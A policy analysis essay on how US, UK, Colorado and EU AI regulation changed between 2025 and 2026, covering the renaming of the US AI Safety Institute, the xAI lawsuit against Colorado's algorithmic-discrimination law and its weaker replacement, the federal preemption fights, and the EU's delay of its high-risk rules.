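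Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit EleutherAI and worked with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plans "to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether anyone in the White House was involved, or whether the new wording would change most of the researchers' work.

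On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the institute had no power to regulate. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

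Opinions differed on how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's "core mission" was continuing under a new name. Oduro thought the government was giving up on values altogether to pursue innovation. MacKenzie was closer to the truth about security testing, but Oduro was right about discrimination.

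Trump completed the programme on 23 July with an AI Action Plan and several executive orders. The plan proposed cuts to the government's guidance on AI risk, but it also assigned CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models for national-security risks. It called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, a longstanding interest of safety advocates. One of the orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accurate answers. The order did not restrict which models companies could sell to other customers.

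Trump's officials and the ethics critics both spoke of "bias" in AI but meant almost opposite things. Ethics critics used the word for systems that treat people worse because of their race, sex or income. The officials chiefly used it for systems that lean to the left, and they counted some of the corrections that ethics critics had asked for as examples of bias. Removing bias in the officials' sense could therefore mean undoing the ethics critics' work.

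### Did officials rely on the ethics critics?

Of the institute's opponents, Senator Ted Cruz came closest to an argument that ethics critics such as Whittaker or Gebru might have made a year earlier. Transformer reported his opening remarks at the July 2024 committee session on the bill to establish the institute. He said that wealthy entrepreneurs "hype up AI inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous", although the existential dangers were "all theoretical".

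Cruz then proposed an amendment, which the committee adopted, under which the president would forbid federal agencies from saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should assess whether their systems harm some groups more than others. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that he was trying to undo the protections in Biden's order. MeriTalk reported that he called the institute "radical" and objected that NIST had listed "systemic biases" among the risks of AI. Cruz cited no ethics critic. He may have borrowed their dismissal of extinction risk for a speech against their field, but his complaint about entrepreneurs who ask for regulation is just as close to Andreessen's essay of the previous summer.

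David Sacks, the investor whom Trump put in charge of AI policy at the White House, used another argument that the two groups had shared, that regulation can protect large firms from small ones. He described a "doomer industrial complex" with a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. As a venture capitalist, he probably would have known this argument without Bender or Gebru.

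Lutnick's statement contains a third echo, the phrase "demonstrable risks", which Lofgren had used to attack SB 1047. He limited CAISI's evaluations to such risks, but his examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are much the same dangers that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

What the two governments kept is better evidence than what they said.

| Subject of testing | UK institute from February 2025 | US institute from June 2025 |
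| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Main focus | Main focus |
| Loss of human control | Kyle wrote that ministers could not ignore it | Not among Lutnick's examples |
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other programmes | Not among Lutnick's examples |

Kyle pushed aside testing for discrimination, the subject ethics critics cared about most, and kept testing for the speculative dangers they had mocked. He cited the report written under Bengio's leadership to argue that risks might one day come "from the models themselves". An official persuaded by the ethics critics would have made nearly the opposite choices.

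Other causes explain the American changes well. Trump's victory accounts for the repeal, which he had promised thirteen months earlier as a measure against censorship. Budget cuts account for most of the staff losses. The administration was dismissing probationary workers across the government, and the same cuts threatened the NIST staff who ran a subsidy programme for chip factories. Rivalry with China helps explain why the institute survived and what it now does. Cruz warned in 2024 that China would be happy to let Congress handicap American companies, and a year later Lutnick assigned the institute to look for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' models.

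Investors' influence is plain in the choice of officials. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) described the launch of the action plan as a victory lap for accelerationists led by Sacks. One of his colleagues, Sriram Krishnan, was a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Goldman wrote that the worldview of Andreessen's 2023 essay had "almost entirely displaced" the people who worked on ethics and safety under Biden. But investors and AI companies did not always want the same thing. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill to make the institute permanent, and Axios (2024) reported support from technology companies "big and small". Their support probably helped the institute survive, and gave them a friendly government body to deal with.

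In Britain, the most likely outside influence was the American example. Vance had complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship, and three days later Kyle's department named bias and freedom of speech as the two subjects the institute would avoid. Kyle said the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He may have had both the US government and the British public in mind, but none of his published reasons came from the ethics critics.

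An indirect influence is harder to rule out. Ethics critics had helped make it respectable, especially on the left, to laugh at talk of extinction, and this may have made it politically easier to attack anything called "safety", though nobody has measured such an effect. At least one digital-rights group defended the institute when it was in danger. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Meyer in February 2025 that eliminating it would undermine efforts to make AI "safe and effective". More such defenders might have helped in Congress in 2024, but they would probably have achieved little with an administration that was deleting "AI fairness" from its documents.

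What critics wanted for the institutes also matters. A call for legal powers, broader tests or better science weakens an institute only if somebody uses it as a reason for cuts, and officials did not do so in either country. A call for an institute to stop working on risk is different. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), from ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, proposed turning the British body into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations adopt AI. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center complained that the safety institute was too narrow. But its proposal would have moved the institute away from testing for danger, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's would have let it take dangerous products off the market.

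### The return of pre-release testing in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. The White House, which had treated such dangers as exaggerated, now considered the model a national security risk. Platformer reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Its author, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described the government's mood as "a mild panic".

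On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do, and some tests take place in classified settings. Officials were also discussing a formal review of new models. In June an executive order called for a voluntary system that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release.

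The change was smaller at CAISI than in the White House. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had not released. The total may include work from before the centre was renamed, but it makes it unlikely that the institute had shut down. After Trump ended the duty to share test results in January 2025, voluntary testing continued with little publicity until Mythos made it politically important again.

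The reversal is also further evidence on whether ethics critics helped to weaken the institutes. If their scorn for catastrophic risk had sustained the 2025 policy, officials should have needed to answer it before changing course, but they changed course because a model could break into software.

Fairness testing did not return with the rest. NIST's announcement repeatedly mentions national security but never discrimination. A press release may leave things out, but the agreements follow directions from Lutnick and the action plan, and nothing in those directions suggests testing for unequal treatment. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording does not rule out work on bias, but does not restore it either.

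One small exception is NIST's consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other groups, which advises it on how to measure AI. In 2026 the agency removed "Safety" from the consortium's name and gave it six task groups. One covers "bias and limitations of generative tools", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. This group could develop useful methods for finding discrimination, but the consortium's members do not decide what CAISI tests before a release. FedScoop also found no public record of the consortium's meetings or achievements since 2024.

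Some critics of the new reviews feared that the government would test models using its own definition of bias. They predicted in Platformer that the system would let officials hold back a model for answers they considered "woke".

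## The fight over US state AI laws: Colorado's discrimination law and federal preemption

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The law dealt with discrimination rather than extinction, which was close to what ethics critics had been asking for. Two years later, before enforcing any of it, Colorado replaced it with a much weaker law. Meanwhile accelerationists in Washington tried to stop every state from regulating AI, first through Congress and then through the courts.

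### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident. Such decisions concerned education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law excluded spreadsheets and spam filters unless someone used them to make one of these decisions.

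Companies that built such systems ("developers") or used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a hiring tool that rejected one group far more often than another, even if no one intended it.

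If a landlord with 200 employees had bought software to score prospective tenants, the developer would have had to tell the landlord what kind of data it had used to train the software, what the software's known limits were and how it had tested for discrimination. The landlord would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the software's effects at least once a year and tell applicants about the software before making a decision. Rejected applicants would have received the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a person. If the landlord discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

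The legislature made several concessions to business. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met a few other conditions. Courts would presume that a company took reasonable care if it followed the law's procedures. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected tenant could not sue under it.

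Ethics critics valued the law mainly because it made companies look for discrimination. Older civil-rights laws depend heavily on complaints from victims, and a rental applicant rejected by software may not know that the landlord used it, let alone how it scored everyone else. Colorado's law also put duties on both the developers and the users of such software, as California's AB 2930 would have done.

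### Doubts inside Colorado

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns for privacy and civil rights. Other state officials also wanted to revisit the law, and CFO Dive reports that they worried about its effects on innovation and competition. In May 2025 Polis, Senator Michael Bennet, the mayor of Denver and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, asked the legislature for more time in a joint letter. Rocky Mountain Voice later cited the letter as a sign of how little support the law had among the officials responsible for it.

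Legislators failed to agree on amendments that spring. Polis then called a special session for August, partly to deal with the law. Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act delayed, further revisions likely* counted four competing proposals to amend it. The legislature adopted none of them and only moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* attributes the special session to compliance costs, industry lobbying and the expense to the state. Colorado's budget director estimated that the law would cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis put the figure as high as $6 million. Those sums are modest for a state and of little use for estimating the cost to a private employer.

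### The ten-year moratorium

Polis also supported a plan in Congress that would have stopped his state from enforcing its law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. When a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, it is called preemption. This was an extreme case because Congress offered no federal AI rules to replace the state laws.

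The Senate allows only certain kinds of provision in a budget bill, so Senator Ted Cruz's committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the committee's version of 5 June tied it to $500 million in new broadband funding. At the end of the month, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

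Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July, during a voting session that lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Cantwell said the Senate had shown that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

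The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz voted to delete the moratorium once he had lost, and Andrews reports that the five-year version had momentum until Blackburn abandoned it. Her exceptions also show which state laws were popular among Republicans. They covered laws protecting children and performers, but the compromise as described had no exception for laws on discrimination in hiring or housing. If she had kept to the deal, Congress might well have ended Colorado's law on algorithms while preserving Tennessee's law on imitating singers' voices.

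### Who signed the letters

EPIC counts 40 state attorneys general, hundreds of state legislators and hundreds of public-interest organisations among the moratorium's opponents, and describes the opposition as bipartisan. Weiser was one of the 40, so Colorado's governor and attorney general were on opposite sides, although both had doubts about the state's law. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* reported that both states and advocacy groups celebrated the vote.

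In May 2025 Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised one of the largest letters, with 141 signatories. They included the civil-rights organisation Southern Poverty Law Center, Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, and a union of workers at Google's parent company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic separately argued in the New York Times in June that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze. He wanted a federal transparency standard for the companies building the most advanced models, the kind of remedy safety advocates favoured.

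How far ethics groups and safety groups acted together is less clear. EPIC's totals do not separate the two, so they are better evidence of how many people opposed the moratorium than of a reconciliation between the camps. Someone who cared about only one camp's concerns also had sufficient reason to sign a letter against the moratorium, because it would have stopped both laws on biased hiring software and laws on catastrophic risk, such as the bill Scott Wiener was then promoting in California.

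### The order that named Colorado

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and to withhold part of a federal broadband programme's money from the states that had them.
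- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when a state law would make AI outputs deceptive.
- The president's advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override state rules.

The order cited Colorado's law as its example of a flawed state AI law. It said that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. The framework asked Congress to replace burdensome state laws with one national standard, but to let states keep general protections for children.

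The FTC followed in July with a proposed policy statement. The agency warned that companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states might be deceiving consumers and could face federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company might have to choose between breaking a state law and risking a federal case. Colorado had already repealed the law named in the proposal, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

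The complaint about false results has some basis. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 10% of applicants in one group and 20% in another will fail to repay. A lender required to approve both groups at the same rate would have to ignore some of that information. But Colorado never required equal approval rates. Its law required reasonable care against unlawful impact, and American discrimination law generally lets a company keep a practice that serves a genuine business need if no fairer practice would meet that need equally well. A lender can also change how it decides whom to lend to without telling anyone anything false.

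### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April 2026. It brought constitutional claims involving free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The company argued that the law would make developers rebuild their models to express views the state preferred. It also called the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports.

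Musk had endorsed California's SB 1047 less than two years earlier, so he could evidently take catastrophic risk seriously and still object to a law on discrimination.

The Justice Department asked to join xAI's side on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs calls this the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. Harmeet Dhillon, head of the department's civil rights division, attacked a clause that exempted systems used solely to widen an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Rocky Mountain Voice quotes her complaint that Colorado permitted discrimination for "good purposes". The clause was probably the most vulnerable part of the law, since the Supreme Court has become hostile to programmes that take race into account. Legislators could have deleted it, though, and kept the rest of the law.

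On the day the Justice Department intervened, Weiser joined a motion to suspend enforcement and said he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until his office had finished writing the rules for it, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred him from even opening an investigation. Because the parties had agreed to the pause, the magistrate judge did not have to decide whether the law was constitutional, and no court has decided that question since.

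### The replacement of May 2026

Colorado's legislators introduced a new bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the voting record in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a bipartisan committee had recommended the changes amid concerns about overregulation, which were also evident in Trump's preemption efforts and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act.

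The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers nearly the same decisions as the earlier law, apart from legal services, but requires much less of companies.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care against discrimination | On developers and deployers | None |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | On most deployers with 50 or more employees | None |
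| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, correction of data, human review where technically feasible | Description of the software's role, correction of data, human review where "commercially reasonable" |
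| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

CFO Dive notes that the new law drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. EPIC said Colorado had removed the important protections: the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also objected that many of the organisations likely to use such software are exempt. For instance, most of the duties apply to hospitals and other health-care bodies only when they make employment decisions.

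Rodriguez and his co-sponsors defended the bill as a balance. People who lose a home, a job or their health cover because of an automated decision "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The notices may help some people find mistakes in their records, but they are much less likely to reveal discrimination, because a rejected applicant cannot see how the software treated other applicants.

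The replacement makes one useful addition by requiring courts to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. A small employer that buys a biased tool from a large vendor therefore has some protection that the 2024 law lacked, but only if a victim finds enough evidence to sue.

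The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has to use that money to write detailed rules for much of the state's economy, so it is unlikely to go looking for violations.

### What is in force in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Colorado is enforcing neither law. Most of the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies only to decisions made on or after that date. The sections requiring the attorney general to write rules took effect when Polis signed the bill.

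The repeal of the 2024 law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties may have been in force since 30 June. Lawyers do not treat them as having started, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented". The question matters little in practice, because only the attorney general could have enforced those duties and the court order forbids him to. The state's ordinary discrimination laws apply to decisions made with software, as they did before 2024.

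Enforcement will not begin on 1 January either. The court's order also covers the replacement law, and protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final rules. If the state adopted them on 1 January, xAI could wait until the 29th to file, and the judge would then need time to decide. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too, although EPIC thought the changes might have removed some or all of the grounds for their case.

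The state published draft rules on 6 October, and both sides asked for changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the companies' main business lobby, that no duties apply until twelve months after the final rules. This would again delay a law that legislators had already weakened, largely to satisfy business. He also complained that the promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind the attorney general later. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

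### The case for one national standard

The best argument for preemption is that a firm trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can either build different versions for different states or follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. If it follows the strictest rules, voters in Ohio are subject to rules that legislators in Denver or Sacramento wrote. After the Senate vote, Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and almost 1,000 more under consideration.

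States also disagree on basic definitions. Colorado's 2024 law covered software that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, and the replacement covers software that can "materially influence" one. California's new rules on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds vastly different. A company that screens job applicants in both states needs two legal analyses of the same product. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes AI regulation as fragmenting.

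These costs fall hardest on small firms. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20,000 a year in each of 20 states, the total would be $400,000, or 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $2 million and 0.02% for one that takes in $2 billion. Fixed costs generally work this way, which gives some support to Andreessen's complaint about incumbents.

Accelerationists can add that federal law has long forbidden discrimination in employment, housing and lending, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Colorado's 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so it banned little that was not already illegal. On this view, companies had to pay for assessments every year to show that they were complying with existing laws.

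### What rights groups answer

EPIC replies that states should be able to protect their residents from harmful technology, and it has asked the federal government for such protections too. This answers only part of the accelerationist case. Groups that favour federal civil-rights rules cannot object to national standards in general, so the disagreement is about whether federal law should set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A floor would protect people in states that pass no laws of their own, but companies would still face different rules in different states. A ceiling would give companies a single standard, but rights groups would accept it only if the federal rules were strong.

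The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have prevented fifty different state AI laws, but it included no federal rules to replace them, so no AI law would have covered most people. After it failed, Senator Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on a federal framework, which is the more defensible version of the argument for a single national standard.

The argument from existing law is weakened by the fact that a right is of little use to someone who cannot discover that a company has violated it. Colorado's law would have produced evidence of violations through the assessments that accelerationists regard as duplication. In April 2025, Trump also ordered federal agencies to give up much of their enforcement against practices that have a discriminatory impact without discriminatory intent. Software is most likely to cause this kind of discrimination, so people who relied on existing federal law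 in 2026 depended on an administration that had stopped enforcing part of it.

Colorado's legislators had anticipated some of the objections about cost. The 2024 law exempted small deployers from the most expensive duties and accepted an assessment that a company had made for another jurisdiction if it was reasonably similar. Twenty states with laws like Colorado's would therefore not have required twenty separate assessments. But small developers had no equivalent exemption, and the accelerationists' complaint about that was fair. Neither side could say much about the actual amounts. In October 2026, Crenshaw objected that Colorado had never published a quantitative estimate of what its new rules would cost businesses. This was a reasonable objection, but it also meant that industry had spent two years calling the burden excessive without an official figure.

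### Bargains in Congress

In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year.

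As worded, this draft threatened state safety laws more than laws like Colorado's. California's SB 53 regulates how companies develop the largest models, whereas Colorado's replacement law mostly regulates what employers, lenders and landlords do with software. The distinction is not clear-cut, however, because Colorado also requires developers to document their products. Companies would also have had every reason to ask a court to read the ban broadly.

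Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft within days, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, but because it thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Tougher federal controls on advanced models could address that complaint, but they would not help a union that wanted states to remain free to regulate how employers use AI.

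Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. Safety advocates had wanted such powers since 2023. Ethics critics would have gained a duty of care too, but its value to them depended on whether it covered discrimination. They would also have lost the ability to seek AI rules from state legislatures, which had been more willing than Congress to write the ones they wanted.

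## The EU's 2026 delay of its high-risk rules

While Colorado was replacing its discrimination law, the European Union postponed its rules on AI in hiring, lending, schooling and policing from August 2026 to December 2027. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EU legislators adopted in June 2026. The Omnibus barely changed the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August. Judging by the dates alone, the EU delayed the part of its AI Act that ethics critics cared about most and went ahead with the part that safety advocates cared about most, but the details are more complicated. The quarrel between the two camps had little to do with the outcome.

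### The new timetable

The Commission proposed this omnibus, a bill that amends several existing laws at once, on 19 November 2025 as part of a campaign to cut regulation. The campaign drew on a report about Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that the Commission first wanted the rules for standalone systems to begin six months after it confirmed that technical standards or similar tools were ready, and the rules for AI built into products twelve months after. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Parliament and the Council made these the fixed start dates.

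Parliament backed its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The negotiators had hoped to finish in April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were still arguing over which regulated products the Act should cover. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, mostly because members abstained. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

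The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates:

| Rules | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
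| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The sixteen-month delay will amount to an exemption for some systems. The 2024 Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules began, unless their design later changed significantly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final omnibus, moves that cut-off along with the start date and applies it to a whole "type and model". A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2030 without meeting the requirements. Among exempted systems, only those meant for public authorities must comply by a set date, 2 August 2030.

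*AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, predicts that vendors will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. They have an incentive to do so, because systems already on the market by then are exempt until they change significantly. But vendors revise software often, so many of these exemptions may not last long, depending on what regulators count as a significant change.

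### A job applicant rejected in September 2026

Suppose a woman applies to a private company in September 2026, and CV-screening software first sold in late August ranks her too low for an interview. Even under the old timetable, the Act would have exempted the software if it had already been on sale in July and had not changed since. Many of the tools employers were using that September must have been at least that old, so applicants that month lost less protection because of the delay than the headline dates suggest.

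CV screening is a high-risk use, so under the old dates the vendor would have had to examine its training data for bias, manage the risks it found, document the system and design it so that a person could oversee it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* adds accuracy, robustness and monitoring to the list of postponed safeguards. The employer would have had to put a competent person in charge of the software, keep its logs and tell the applicant it was being used. Under Article 86 of the Act, the applicant could then have asked the employer to explain the software's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A private employer would not normally have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights, since that duty falls mainly on public bodies, lenders and insurers.

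Under the new dates, none of these duties binds the vendor or the employer. The omnibus did not move Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally began on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that puts CV screening in that category does not apply until December 2027. The employer could also cite the exemption for systems already on the market. The applicant would probably lose the argument, and she might lose again in 2028 if the company were still using the same version.

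Job applicants still have some legal protection. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made by software alone, but an employer can argue that a person decided if a recruiter approved the software's ranking. European equality law forbids discrimination and shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest it, but those facts are hard to get. The European Commission makes this point in its case for the AI Act, calling existing law "insufficient" and citing a hiring decision as an example of unfairness that people may find hard to detect.

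The old timetable might not have helped her quickly either. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for the Act. In many countries she might have had a right in September 2026 but no office ready to take her complaint.

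### The liability directive the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI, giving discrimination in recruitment as an example. Rejected job applicants lost the prospect of that help before the high-risk rules were delayed.

Under the proposal, if an applicant showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order the vendor or the employer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company refused, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care. If the applicant established a breach that was reasonably likely to have affected the ranking, the court would also presume that the breach caused the result. The company could then try to prove otherwise.

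The Commission announced in February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, that it would withdraw the proposed liability directive because it expected no agreement. Although the withdrawal looked like a concession because Vance had just attacked European regulation at the summit, the Commission's yearly work programme takes longer than a day to prepare, and France had questioned the proposal well before Donald Trump's election. Technology industry associations had argued that the directive was unnecessary because the EU had just revised its product liability law to cover software. Consumer and digital-rights groups had wanted stronger liability rules. Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, Axel Voss, the conservative who had resisted a wider high-risk category in 2023, opposed the withdrawal.

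The industry's argument holds for a patient injured by a faulty medical device, who can claim under the revised product law if the device was sold from 9 December 2026, but not for a rejected job applicant. That law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.

Even if the directive had been adopted, it would probably have come too late for September 2026, since governments would have needed time to write it into national law. It would have worked best alongside the high-risk rules, because claimants could have used violations of those rules to prove fault. The withdrawal and the delay therefore make each other worse for people who suspect software has treated them unfairly.

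### Standards, cost and competitiveness

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into procedures that companies can follow and inspectors can check. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without them, every vendor has to guess what an inspector will accept. The omnibus's preamble also cites governments' slowness in setting up their authorities, and concludes that compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected. Niestadt quotes no rights group that accepts this reasoning, but Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE found the extension reasonable.

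The Commission estimated that its proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from relaxing a duty to train staff. The new timetable for high-risk systems accounted for between €68 million and €204 million, less than half a euro per EU resident. The Commission described the amendments as "technical in nature" and carried out no impact assessment, so it published no comparable estimate of what the delay would cost people turned down by a faulty system.

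Companies wanted the delay for different reasons and in different forms:

- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the fixed dates that became law.
- Telecoms associations wanted the rules to wait until a full year after the standards were ready.
- SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on the standards and on official guidance.
- A group of business organisations wanted sectors that already have product-safety laws to deal with AI through those laws.

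In the Commission's consultation, small and medium-sized firms asked mainly for guidance and tools, not changes to the law. The delay gave Mistral somewhat less than the two-year pause it had supported in 2025.

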